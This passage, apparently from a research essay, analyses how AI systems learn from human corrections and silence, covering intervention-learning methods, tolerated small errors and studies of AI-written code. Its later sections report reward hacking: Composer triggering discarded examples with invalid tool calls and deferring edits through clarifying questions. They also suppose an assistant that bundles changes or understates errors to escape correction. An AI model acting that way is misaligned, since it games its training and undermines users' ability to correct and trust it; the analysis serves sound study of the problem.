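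The model also uses a single probability of silence for all wrong actions, whatever their size. In the office example, the user stays silent after 84% of 2-minute errors and almost no 10-minute ones. Before any silence, small errors are three times as common as large ones, so the average is 63%. Using that average, the software would correctly estimate a 30% chance of some error after one silence. After ten independent silences, it would estimate 0.7%, but the correct figure is 8%. The estimate is too low because the average understates how often the user stays silent after small errors, the only ones left after the first silence.

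Trainers can also change what they mean by silence. In the first dog study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began with mostly rewards ended with frequent rewards and punishments. One participant described letting mistakes pass at first because the dog was new to the task, and punishing them once it had learned. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) studies feedback that depends on how the learner currently behaves. If a trainer stops praising a learner once it performs well, a fixed interpretation of silence can make correct behavior look like a mistake.

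### The Pac-Man experiment

The best-known evidence for reading silence as approval comes from *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), in which 26 volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They stayed silent about 30% of the time.

At first, the researchers gave no instructions about silence. They then told half the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups judged the same games again in mirror image, so the researchers could compare feedback on the same moves without making the repetition obvious.

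The software then played 1,000 games, using the feedback to adjust how it chose moves. Its method, policy shaping, treats each comment as a verdict on one action and assumes that a verdict is right with probability C, which the researchers set at 0.7. If an action has received Δ more positive verdicts than negative ones, the chance that it is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

One positive verdict gives 70% and ten give 99.98%. The formula treats verdicts as independent. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is an approximation, because a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If the teacher's judgement never changed, ten verdicts would still give only 70%. The same problem arises when each silence is read as a positive verdict.

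The software did better on feedback given before the instructions when it treated silence as good than as bad. This held even for feedback from people who had been expecting silence to count as bad. The researchers suggest that people may have a strong tendency to use silence to mean approval, and that instructions only disrupt this tendency.

The instructions certainly affected the feedback. The table shows the average scores on the two boards.

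| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as good made their feedback less useful. The researchers had also asked this group to press the "correct" key only when sure that Pac-Man had taken the best action, so the software may have received too little positive feedback.

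Cederborg and colleagues give good reason to doubt that the teachers' silence itself expressed much approval. When they labelled every action in the videos as good, without using any human feedback, the software did significantly better than when they labelled every action as bad. The researchers had played the games in the videos themselves and won some of them, whereas random play almost always gets Pac-Man killed. At the start of training, almost any move from the videos was therefore likely to be better than one the software had never seen. Reading silence as good may have helped mainly because it encouraged the software to copy decent play. Training the software on videos of bad play would be a useful test of this explanation, and the researchers call for experiments in more varied settings.

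### When silence can pass for approval

The dog and Pac-Man studies may seem to disagree about silence because their learners started from very different positions. The dog knew nothing, and a random move was right only a quarter of the time. Many trainers also rewarded only right moves. In the Pac-Man videos, most moves were probably reasonable to begin with, so it was fair to guess that a move nobody commented on was good, even if the silence meant nothing.

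Small errors also matter little in Pac-Man, where a wasted step loses 1 point and being caught by a ghost loses 500. A teacher who says nothing about a slow route therefore does little harm to the score. Tolerance can even help, because there are several ways to win. The simulated teacher accepted only one of them and marked other good moves as bad, which may be why the human teachers outperformed it.

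The starting probabilities matter as much in the office as they did with Wang and colleagues' good and poor robots. Suppose a good assistant's new habits are right 90% of the time, with a 9% chance of a 2-minute error and a 1% chance of a 10-minute one. After one silence, the chance that a habit is right is 92%, so software that treated silence as approval would be wrong 8% of the time. With a poor assistant, for which the starting chances are 20%, 60% and 20%, it would be wrong 72% of the time.

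Reading silence as approval is therefore reasonable if the machine usually behaves well, the person is watching and would object to anything serious, and the errors that go uncorrected matter little. It fails if the person wasn't looking or uses silence to mark mistakes. It also fails if small errors are common and the person has come to tolerate them, because more silence then raises the software's confidence without improving its accuracy. In the taxi receipt example, a user who tolerates the errors loses an expected 0.6 minutes or so on every receipt for as long as the assistant keeps filing them that way.

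## How tolerated errors add up

Losing 0.6 minutes on a receipt hardly matters, but the threshold limits only the user's loss from a single error, not how often errors happen or how many other people they affect.

### Twenty receipts a day

Suppose the assistant misplaces 20 receipts a day, and each error loses the user 2 minutes if it is left uncorrected. A user who leaves them all loses 40 minutes a day, while correcting them one by one would take 60.

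Under the sharp rule, no tolerated error loses more than c, so T separate decisions can lose at most T × c. With 20 decisions and a c of 3 minutes, the maximum is 60 minutes, and 20 tolerated errors of 2.9 minutes each would lose 58. The usual 1-minute noise raises the maximum only slightly. With that noise, the average loss per error, including time spent on corrections, is at most about 3.17 minutes, which occurs when each error is about 3.75 minutes.

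Because the user stops the large errors, small ones make up most of the remaining loss. Consider a day with one outdated agenda and 20 misplaced receipts. Without supervision, the user loses 10 minutes to the agenda and 40 to the receipts. With it, the user spends 3 minutes correcting the agenda and loses about 43 on the receipts, including time spent on a few corrections that weren't worth making. Supervision saves only about 4 minutes in total, even though the user caught the only serious error.

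Whether the user could avoid the 40 minutes depends on what causes the errors. If one standing instruction that takes 12 minutes to write would fix all the filing, it saves more time than it takes on the first day, and a user who never writes it loses 800 minutes in a month of 20 working days. If the errors come from 20 separate faults that each recur daily, writing an instruction for each takes 240 minutes and saves time overall from the seventh day. If the errors are unrelated slips that never recur, there is no lasting fault to fix. A user who judges each receipt on its own behaves the same way in all three cases.

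### Losses to other people

If 1,000 users each lose 40 minutes a day, they lose about 667 hours a day in total, but each user sees only their own 40 minutes.

Some errors don't affect the user at all. Suppose the assistant writes long-winded messages that take each recipient an extra minute to read. D is 0 for the user, so the correction rate is about 0.1%. A message to ten colleagues still wastes 10 minutes of their time in total, as much as the outdated agenda. The user would step in only if they valued a colleague's minute at more than 30% of their own, because 0.3 × 10 = 3.

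In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9%) described AI as moving work to recipients instead of eliminating it. When senders skipped review or editing, recipients had to check claims or redo the work. Some recipients then trusted the sender less, so skipping these steps may eventually hurt the sender too.

BetterUp, a coaching company, surveyed 1,150 US desk workers in September 2025 about AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance. It reports that 40% had received some in the previous month, that each case took about two hours to deal with, and that this amounted to $186 per employee per month. According to a BetterUp researcher quoted in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop*, only about 20 minutes of that time was extra compared with what recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 covers the full two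 hours, the extra amount is about $31. The $186 seems to apply only to the 40% who received such content, since only that reading matches BetterUp's total of $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These are workers' own estimates, but they suggest that senders overlook a real loss.

### Small adjustment costs in economics

Economists have studied how a small cost of changing something can keep a much larger loss in place. Mankiw (1985), in *Small Menu Costs and Large Business Cycles*, models a monopoly that sets its price in advance and can change it later only by paying a "menu cost", such as the cost of printing a new catalogue. If the firm's costs and the amounts its customers are willing to pay all fall by 1%, so does the most profitable price. But profit changes very little near its maximum, so the firm loses hardly anything by keeping the old price. Customers lose much more, because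 the price was already above the cost of production and the firm now misses sales that would have been worth more to the buyers than the goods cost to make.

In the model, if a 1% higher price reduces sales by about 2%, the firm loses only 0.01% of its profit by not adjusting. The combined gain of the firm and its customers falls by about 0.67%, and in money this loss is over 200 times the firm's own. If a 1% higher price reduces sales by about 10%, the combined loss is 23 times the firm's own. A tiny menu cost can therefore stop the firm from making a change that would benefit the firm and its customers overall. George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in the same year that simple inertia can have a similar effect, because each firm loses so little by not adjusting.

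The long-winded messages fit this model well, because the user would bear the whole effort of correcting them and the colleagues would get the benefit. The misplaced receipts don't fit, because the user bears both the effort and the loss. The 40 minutes lost are just the sum of the user's 20 small losses, with no larger loss to other people.

The comparison is also weaker for lasting errors. Nath and Stretcher (2005), who extend Mankiw's model to several periods, find that it may take relatively large menu costs to stop firms from adjusting to a change they believe is permanent. A user has a similar reason to fix a filing fault that will return every day.

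Failing to adjust a price doesn't always do harm in Mankiw's model. If demand rises and the price stays too low, the firm and its customers can be better off in total. An assistant that takes 2 extra minutes of its user's time to make a message clearer for ten people might be similar. But unlike a price, an assistant may learn from being left uncorrected.

### Gradual worsening

Suppose the assistant's expense reports get slightly untidier each day, so that the user loses half a minute more than the day before. By day 20, the user is losing 10 minutes a day. Whether the user steps in depends on the *reference point*, the behaviour they compare the latest report with. The table uses the noisy rule and assumes the user hasn't already stepped in.

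| Day | Loss that day | Chance of stepping in, compared with a perfect report | Chance of stepping in, compared with yesterday's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 minute | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 minutes | 16% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 3 minutes | 50% | 0.6% |
| 8 | 4 minutes | 84% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 10 minutes | nearly 100% | 0.6% |

If the user's judgement varies independently from day to day, a user with a fixed standard has about a 99% chance of stepping in by day 8. A user who compares each report with the previous day's has an 88% chance of staying silent through day 20 and losing 105 minutes by then.

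Most people probably fall somewhere between the two. Suppose that after each report, the user's standard moves a fraction a of the way towards what the assistant has just done. If the reports get worse by d minutes a day, the gap g between the report and the standard changes from one day to the next according to

g(next day) = (1 − a) × g(today) + d

The gap levels off at d/a. Under the sharp rule, the user steps in only if d/a is greater than c. With d at 0.5 and c at 3, a user whose standard moves by a quarter of the gap each day never sees a gap of more than 2 minutes, and so never steps in, however bad the reports become. If the standard moves by a tenth, the user steps in on day 9, when the daily loss is 4.5 minutes. With a fixed standard, the user would step in on day 7. If the standard moves at all, the user will never correct reports that worsen slowly enough.

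It is unclear how far people's standards move. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people supervising agents that operate a computer had a "subjective and changing sense of correctness", but a changing standard need not move towards the agent's behaviour. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that people were more accepting of others' unethical behaviour when it worsened gradually than when it changed abruptly. That would be more direct evidence, but it deserves little weight for now because the paper is on the list of Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Gino's joint papers came from, after doubts arose about data in some of her other work.

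Code can worsen gradually as programming agents extend it. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 agents write programs and then extend their own code at a series of checkpoints, each with new requirements. One measure was *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Erosion rose in 77% of runs, by an average of 2.6 percentage points per checkpoint. At that rate, erosion would rise 18 points over the seven steps of the longest problems, but a reviewer who compared each version only with the previous one would see a rise of 2.6 points each time.

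Erosion rose in 53% of cases in mostly human-written code from 473 software projects, with a median of 0.5 points per step. The steps aren't strictly comparable, because a checkpoint adds new requirements, while the human steps were between randomly sampled changes. Telling the agents to avoid sloppy code made their initial code better but mostly didn't slow its decline. No person reviewed the code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this decline people would have accepted.

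### Learning from tolerated behaviour

A user's tolerance can change what the assistant normally does, even when the standard is fixed. Suppose the assistant files a receipt in its usual way half the time, and the other half takes a shortcut that loses the user 2 minutes more than the usual way. At the end of each month, it averages all the filing that the user didn't correct and adopts that average as its new usual way.

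Under the sharp rule, the user lets both versions pass in the first month, and the usual loss rises from 0 to 1 minute. In the second month, the two versions lose 1 and 3 minutes. Both pass again, because the user corrects only losses of more than 3 minutes, and the usual loss rises to 2. In the third month, the shortcut would lose 4 minutes and the user corrects it every time, so the usual loss stays at 2. With noise, the usual loss is about 0.9 minutes after one month, 1.6 after two and 2.6 after five. The filing was perfect at the start and now loses close to the most time the user will tolerate, although the user's preferences and threshold haven't changed.

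This happens only because every variation is a shortcut. Suppose the usual loss is 2 minutes and the assistant tries versions that lose 0, 2 and 4 minutes equally often. The user corrects most of the 4-minute errors and hardly any of the perfect filing, so the average loss in the uncorrected filing falls to about 1.2 minutes. Copying uncorrected behaviour can therefore improve a machine. Copying moves the machine towards the largest loss the user will tolerate if something else favours worse behaviour, such as shortcuts being faster or using less computing power.

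### Compounding errors in imitation learning

The "compounding errors" of *imitation learning*, in which a machine learns to copy an expert's recorded actions, arise differently. A small mistake takes the machine into a situation that the expert never demonstrated, where it makes more mistakes because it hasn't learned what to do.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell found in 2010 that a machine that errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, as *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the machine gets every step wrong from then on, it makes T − t + 1 mistakes. Multiplying these two quantities and summing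 over every t gives the expected number of mistakes.

With ε at 1%, a machine that makes only isolated mistakes would average 0.2 wrong steps in a 20-step task and 0.4 in a 40-step task. A machine that never recovers from its first mistake would average 2.0 and 7.2. Doubling the length of the task doubles the number of wrong steps when mistakes are isolated and almost quadruples it when the machine never recovers.

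Tolerated errors add up even in familiar situations. The twentieth misplaced receipt wastes 2 minutes, just like the first, so the total loss grows in proportion to the number of receipts. A person who supervises by intervening tends to catch compounding errors, because they usually grow well above the threshold, but lets the misplaced receipts pass because they never reach it. One remedy for compounding errors is to have the expert show what to do in the situations that the machine itself gets into. This can keep the number of mistakes roughly proportional to T, but it doesn't remove errors that the expert sees in those situations and lets pass.

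An error that a user tolerates can still lead to more errors. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse an early mistake, such as a missing filter in a database query, as if it were correct. If the office assistant saves a client's address wrongly and then uses it for ten letters, a user who tolerated the error because it seemed likely to waste 2 minutes may lose 20. Other users may never get to judge the error early on, because an agent can work through several steps before anything reveals it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) counts 38 cases of this kind.

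### Measurements of AI agents' work

No study seems to have directly measured how much people lose when they notice an agent's errors and choose not to correct them. The nearest measurements come from experiments that had no supervisor and from software projects in which nobody recorded why an error remained.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave language models documents from 52 professional fields and asked them to make edits and then undo them. For example, a model had to split a set of accounts by category and then merge it again. A perfect model would return the original document. After ten round trips, or 20 edits, three of the strongest models at the time had lost about a quarter of the content on average.

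Most of the damage came from a few large failures that each lowered the score by at least 10 points. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows roughly how much damage would have remained if a supervisor had repaired every large failure and tolerated everything smaller.

| Model | Content lost after 20 edits | Share due to large failures | Loss from smaller errors |
|---|---|---|---|
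| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.1% | 86.3% | 2.6 points |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 26.9% | 86.1% | 3.7 points |
| GPT 5.4 | 28.5% | 80.9% | 5.4 points |

Small errors were therefore a minor part of the problem here, although losing 3% to 5% of a contract or a set of accounts could still be serious. Newer models have since replaced the models tested, and scores were improving fast, from 14.7% of the content kept by the best GPT model of late 2024 to 71.5% by GPT 5.4.

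Laban and colleagues describe the errors as compounding, but the average loss grew more slowly over time. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip and had lost 28.5% after ten. If it had lost 5.7% of the remaining content each time, the total would have been 44%. The loss continued in a longer test, reaching over 41% after 100 edits.

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic checkers on about 302,600 changes that AI assistants had made to public software and found 484,366 new problems. About 89% were "code smells", flaws such as unused variables that make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Of the problems the researchers could trace, 22.7%, or about 105,000, were still in the latest version of the software.

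Problems more than nine months old had survived about as often (22.8%) as those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers either remove a problem early or leave it for a long time, though it doesn't show that they knew about it. The AI assistants removed slightly more code smells (small flaws) than they added, 439,817 compared with 432,748, but they added more security problems and more bugs than they fixed.

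Accumulated flaws can also slow down later work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with 1,380 similar projects that didn't. The adopters wrote code much faster, but only for the first two months. Warnings from an automatic checker rose by 30% and stayed high. Complexity also rose and stayed high, by 42% according to the paper's results and 25% according to its discussion. Most of the extra warnings came from the projects having more code. After adjusting for that, He and colleagues found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%.

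Their statistical model implies that a project adds about 39% less code in the month after its complexity doubles. (The paper reports 64.5%, apparently from calculating 2^0.718 − 1 instead of 1 − 2^−0.718.) After a 42% rise in complexity, the project would add about 22% less code. The T × c ceiling omits this kind of loss because it counts each flaw separately. If complicated code also takes longer to correct, c rises, and developers will tolerate larger errors.

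Researchers have not yet settled whether AI-written code accumulates such problems faster. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026), a plan for a large study, lists this as an open question.

### Reacting to the running total

People don't always judge errors one at a time. Robot supervisors responded more to stalled progress than to single bad actions, and users of AI tools also seem to value a tool less as its errors accumulate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants saw an AI tool make one, three or five errors and then bid to use it. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, respectively. Whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference.

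Keeping count of the time lost to errors does the most to limit their repetition. A user who notices at the end of the first day that the receipts have taken 40 minutes, and then spends 12 minutes writing a standing instruction, loses 52 minutes instead of 800 over the month. This works only if the user realises that the errors have a common cause.

Some people who notice the total may still accept it. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that even serious errors didn't significantly change how people used AI if they felt it let them do more overall. One business owner kept using a chatbot after it had almost embarrassed her in front of investors. If the office assistant saves someone two hours a day and its errors take up 40 minutes, that person is still 80 minutes ahead. This is a good reason to keep the assistant, but it doesn't justify leaving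 the filing fault uncorrected.

Reacting to progress limits gradual worsening only if the person looks back far enough. If expense reports take half a minute longer each day, today's report takes 2.5 minutes longer than one from five working days ago, which is below the threshold, and 5 minutes longer than one from ten working days ago, which is above it.

It does little about losses to other people, because the person who could correct the machine doesn't see the total. Each of the ten colleagues notices a slightly long message, but the user notices nothing.

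A late correction doesn't prevent a machine from learning to repeat earlier errors. If a user loses patience and corrects the software only at the eighth misplaced receipt, the software may treat the first seven placements as approved.

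## Training objectives that treat silence as approval

Whether the software treats those seven placements as approved depends on its training objective, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower. Some objectives treat an action as acceptable if the person says nothing, while others give it the highest available reward, which makes small errors harder to remove.

### Labelling silence as good enough

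Expert Intervention Learning, the method that Spencer and colleagues used to train their robot car, labels each recorded action by when it happened. The software learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in situation s, and the machine always takes the action with the lowest score. Scores above a fixed number B are unacceptable.

| Part of the recording | What the score should satisfy | Penalty in training |
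|---|---|---|
| Silent stretch | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Last moments before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| The person's own actions | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)), added up over every a′ |

Training minimises the total penalty, with a weight λ on the part that comes from the person's own actions. The researchers set B to 0 and λ to 1. (Taken literally, every penalty is also zero if Q equals B for all actions, so a working version needs a margin or a suitable starting point to rule that out.)

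The penalty for a silent moment is zero whenever Q is at or below B, so silence gives no basis for ranking one acceptable action above another. Spencer and colleagues chose this deliberately, arguing that a machine can learn the best action everywhere only if it asks the expert everywhere. A machine that only needs to act acceptably has to learn just the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable actions.

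The designer also has to decide how many of the machine's actions before a takeover to label as bad. For the car, the researchers chose the last 15 steps, or about 3 metres of driving. If the office assistant labelled only the latest receipt as bad, a correction at the eighth would leave the first seven labelled good enough. If it went back eight actions, it would label all eight receipts as bad, but it might also mislabel correct work done in between.

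Suppose the user sees 100 misplaced receipts, corrects 16 and leaves 84. If each label has the same weight, the 84 silences outweigh the 16 corrections, and the software classes the wrong folder as good enough. But each correction also shows the software the right folder, so it learns to give that folder a lower score, which is better, than the wrong one. The silences are consistent with this, because they require only that the wrong folder score no higher than B. The assistant therefore files the next receipt correctly. Software that copied wherever the user left each receipt would have 84 examples of the wrong folder and 16 of the right one.

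This advantage depends on the user demonstrating the alternative. Spencer and colleagues prove that a machine can learn to stay within the good-enough region from a stop button alone. But with only a stop button, both folders would count as good enough, and the assistant would not learn to prefer the right one. An error that the user never corrects remains with either kind of feedback.

Spencer and colleagues also show why copying corrections isn't always enough. In their example, a machine can turn left or right, and if it turns left, the expert later has to take over. HG-DAgger, which learns only from the takeovers, can copy the expert's recovery perfectly and still turn left every time, because the expert takes over only after the turn. An office assistant trained this way might learn to apologize perfectly for sending outdated agendas without learning to stop sending them.

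In the driving experiments, the car chose at each step from 64 short manoeuvres, scoring each by a weighted sum of features such as turn sharpness and distance to the nearest obstacle. In simulation, where the "expert" was a program with a known cost function, Expert Intervention Learning had a lower error than three other methods given the same number of samples. On the real car, simply copying expert driving had still not produced a collision-free turn after more than 1,680 samples, over five times as many as Expert Intervention Learning needed from the expert.

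However, the trained car drove closer to obstacles than the human did, keeping an average distance of 0.40 metres compared with 0.68 metres in the human's demonstrations. Learning from silence can't be the whole explanation, because the cars trained by HG-DAgger and by plain copying, which don't learn from silence, also drove closer than the human, at 0.44 and 0.34 metres. But it may have contributed, since a car that learns only what the supervisor will accept could well end up closer to the walls than the supervisor would like.

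### A penalty for each correction

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses a reward instead of labels. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries different actions and comes to favour those that lead to more reward. The action just before a person steps in gets −1 and every other action gets 0, so an action met with silence gets the highest possible reward.

RLIF is meant for supervisors who can recognise a mistake but may not correct it well. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, when it would do better to avoid the situation. With RLIF, the car can learn from the fact that the driver stepped in, even if the braking was clumsy.

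The method therefore relies on people stepping in at the right times. Luo and colleagues assume that a person steps in with probability β if the machine's action is worse than the person's own by more than a threshold δ, and with probability 1 − β otherwise. They typically set β to 0.95, which gives a fixed 5% chance of a mistake on either side of the threshold. Under this rule, a person is as likely to step in when the error is just below δ as when there is no error.

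Their main theorem concerns a machine that has learned to earn as much of this reward as possible. It falls short of the best possible behaviour by at most

G + δε / (1 − γ).

G is how far the supervisor falls short of the best behaviour, measured either by their own actions or by the standard they use to judge the machine, whichever is better. ε is how often the machine's action differs from the supervisor's, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before.

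In office terms, suppose the supervisor is perfect, so G is 0, and tolerates errors of up to 3 minutes. With γ at 0.95, the weights of all future steps add up to 20. If the assistant always chooses differently from the user, the limit is 3 × 1 × 20 = 60 minutes, the same as the earlier T × c ceiling for 20 tolerated errors. If it chooses differently a tenth of the time, the limit is 6 minutes. More training doesn't reduce this part of the loss, because the theorem assumes that the machine has learned all it can from the reward.

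The corresponding upper limit on the loss for DAgger, which has an expert label the situations the machine gets into, is the same or higher. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. But a smaller upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, so the comparison depends mainly on the experiments.

### How well the penalty works

In simulation, RLIF did especially well with incompetent supervisors. The table gives results for the weakest supervisor in each task. The pen scores are success rates. For the other tasks, 100 is the score of a reference expert.

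| Task | Supervisor's own level | HG-DAgger | RLIF, supervisor reacts to bad actions | RLIF, supervisor steps in at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | about 10% | 28.5 | 64.0 | 28.3 |
| Walking on two legs | about 20% | 11.9 | 102.9 | 19.1 |
| Hopping | about 15% | 25.2 | 108.0 | 75.1 |

The comparison with random interventions shows that the timing of a correction carries a lot of information. Timing can't explain all of the robot's performance, because the hopping robot scored 75.1 even when the interventions were random. The researchers had given the software 50 recordings of expert hopping to start with, which probably helped.

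The timing of interventions is useful only if the supervisor judges well. Luo and colleagues kept the actions of the weak supervisor in the walking task the same but replaced the value function that decided when to step in. The robot scored 103 with the best of three value functions, 67 with the middle one, and 34 with the worst.

These simulations hardly test what happens to tolerated errors, because the researchers had the simulated supervisor step in when the robot's action was worth roughly 3% less than the supervisor's own. The office user, who puts up with most 2-minute errors, is far more tolerant.

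Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. It learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in six rounds of training, or about 20 minutes, and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It learned to unfold a cloth in seven rounds, with a 95% success rate. These are good results for so little human time, but the tests counted only success and failure, so they couldn't show whether the robot was slower or rougher than its supervisor would have liked.

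RLIF did worse when Teegavarapu and colleagues tested it with real supervisors. It failed to learn within the allowed number of steps, while HG-DAgger had some success. One possible reason is that people tend to step in after a stretch of poor progress. The action just before the takeover may then be no worse than earlier ones, and RLIF needs more data to identify where the trouble began.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, gives a bonus to the person's corrective actions instead of penalising what came before. It also uses an ordinary reward for completing the task, so silence has no effect on the reward. But if the software passes the bonus back to earlier actions, the robot learns to get into trouble so that somebody will help. Q-OIL prevents this by estimating future rewards with a separate value function that leaves out the bonus. Without that separation, success rates fell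 as the bonus grew.

### What the reward is for removing a small error

Under RLIF's own assumption about supervisors, reducing an error that is already below δ earns nothing. The noisy threshold rule is a little more favourable, because people sometimes correct small errors too. If each correction gives a reward of −1, the expected reward for an error of D minutes is

−Φ((D − c) / s).

The next table shows what the office assistant would gain by making an error one minute smaller, with c at 3 minutes and s at 1.

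| Change in the error loss | Time saved if the user doesn't correct it | Fall in the correction rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 10 to 9 minutes | 1 minute | nearly 0 |
| From 4 to 3 minutes | 1 minute | 34 percentage points |
| From 3 to 2 minutes | 1 minute | 34 percentage points |
| From 2 to 1 minutes | 1 minute | 14 percentage points |
| From 1 to 0 minutes | 1 minute | 2 percentage points |

The assistant gains 16 times as much expected reward by cutting the error from 3 minutes to 2 as by cutting it from 1 minute to 0. The difference is even larger for very small changes. The slope of the expected reward is −φ((D − c)/s)/s, where φ is the height of the bell curve. The reward therefore rises by 0.40 per minute taken off the error at the threshold, but by only 0.0044 per minute near zero. The ratio of these rates is exp(c²/(2s²)) = exp(4.5), or about 90.

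This ratio depends heavily on s, the invented figure for noise. The reward would be only 1.6 times as steep at the threshold as near zero if s were 3 minutes, but about 66 million times as steep if s were half a minute. A supervisor with precise judgement therefore rewards the machine less for removing small errors than one with erratic judgement.

A weak incentive matters most when another incentive opposes it. Suppose training also rewards speed, and each extra minute of error saves the assistant enough work to earn 0.05. The assistant then does best by leaving an error of just under a minute, where the gain from speed equals the gain from fewer corrections. With 20 receipts a day, the user loses about 19 minutes but corrects only about 2% of the receipts, so the assistant's record looks excellent.

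The reward also depends only on the difference between D and c. At present, the user corrects 16% of misplaced receipts. If the assistant reduces the time lost to an uncorrected error from 2 minutes to 1, the correction rate falls to 2.3%. If it leaves that time unchanged but makes correcting take 4 minutes instead of 3, the rate also falls to 2.3%, and the reward is the same. But a misplaced receipt takes the user an average of 1.05 minutes, including corrections, in the first case and 2.05 in the second. Correcting an outdated agenda also takes a minute longer in the second case.

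Luo and colleagues don't report a robot making itself harder to correct, and a robot arm has few ways to do so. An AI office assistant has more ways, such as combining 20 changes in one step so that undoing one means undoing all of them. It could also write a summary that makes an error seem to waste a minute less of the user's time than it does, which would have the same effect on the reward. The assistant wouldn't need to intend any of this, because training would favour such habits if they appeared by chance and made corrections rarer.

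### Avoiding corrections without doing the job

A penalty for corrections does not reward a machine for doing its task. If nobody steps in when the machine does nothing, it scores as well as it would for perfect work. People supervising robots tend to step in when progress stalls, which gives some protection against idleness, but only if they treat inaction as a fault.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives an example from Lunar Lander, a computer game about landing a spacecraft safely. When interventions depended on the craft's vertical speed, RLIF learned to avoid them by staying away from the ground. The paper's alternative method, RIFT, which adjusts an existing policy, learned to avoid them by landing successfully. Both methods were trained under the same supervisor's rule, so the lack of corrections alone didn't determine whether the craft would land. When the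 interventions also covered speeds that were normal for an expert, RIFT approached the landing area more slowly than the expert did.

The AI company Cursor met a similar problem when it trained Composer, its coding model, on the responses of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for signs of decline before releasing the new version. Cursor uses real people partly because they are much harder to simulate than the computers on which the model runs its commands.

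The company compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. After the training, the model's edits stayed in the users' code 2.28% more often. Users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

The gains are modest and were measured by the company that sells the product, but they come from real work. The faster responses are a clear benefit. The other two measures depend on what users do about a flawed edit. Users may keep an edit because it is good or because its flaws aren't worth removing. They may complain less because errors have disappeared or have become just small enough to tolerate. The figures don't show how much of the improvement came from each.

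Composer also found ways to avoid negative rewards without writing better code. At first, the company discarded any training example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at the task, because the discarded example brought no penalty. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

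In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often the right thing to do, but because of a quirk in the reward function, nothing pushed the model back towards editing as its questions became more frequent. The engineers noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. They write that editing would otherwise have dropped steeply.

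Both cases are good evidence that a model can learn to avoid a penalty instead of the mistake it was meant to discourage, but they are not evidence about thresholds. Composer avoided the penalties by giving the user no edit to judge, so it didn't matter how large an error the user would have tolerated. To show that training had settled on errors just below the threshold, the company would have to measure the size of the flaws in edits that users left alone.

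Such *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what its designers wanted, also occurs outside training on user responses. Cursor has since reported it in a newer model, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks with automatic tests.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in real use than on a benchmark, because users need to get something done, and that each attempt therefore serves as a bug report. This is convincing for broken tool calls and needless questions, which obstruct the user's work and show up in the company's monitoring, but less so for tolerated errors, because users by definition don't react to them. If Composer drifted towards such errors, users would still keep its edits and rarely complain.

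The company expects feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users may return only every few hours and will then judge a complete result instead of a single edit. They could correct more small errors because they can address several at once, but they could also overlook more of them in the larger amount of work.

### Counting silence against the machine

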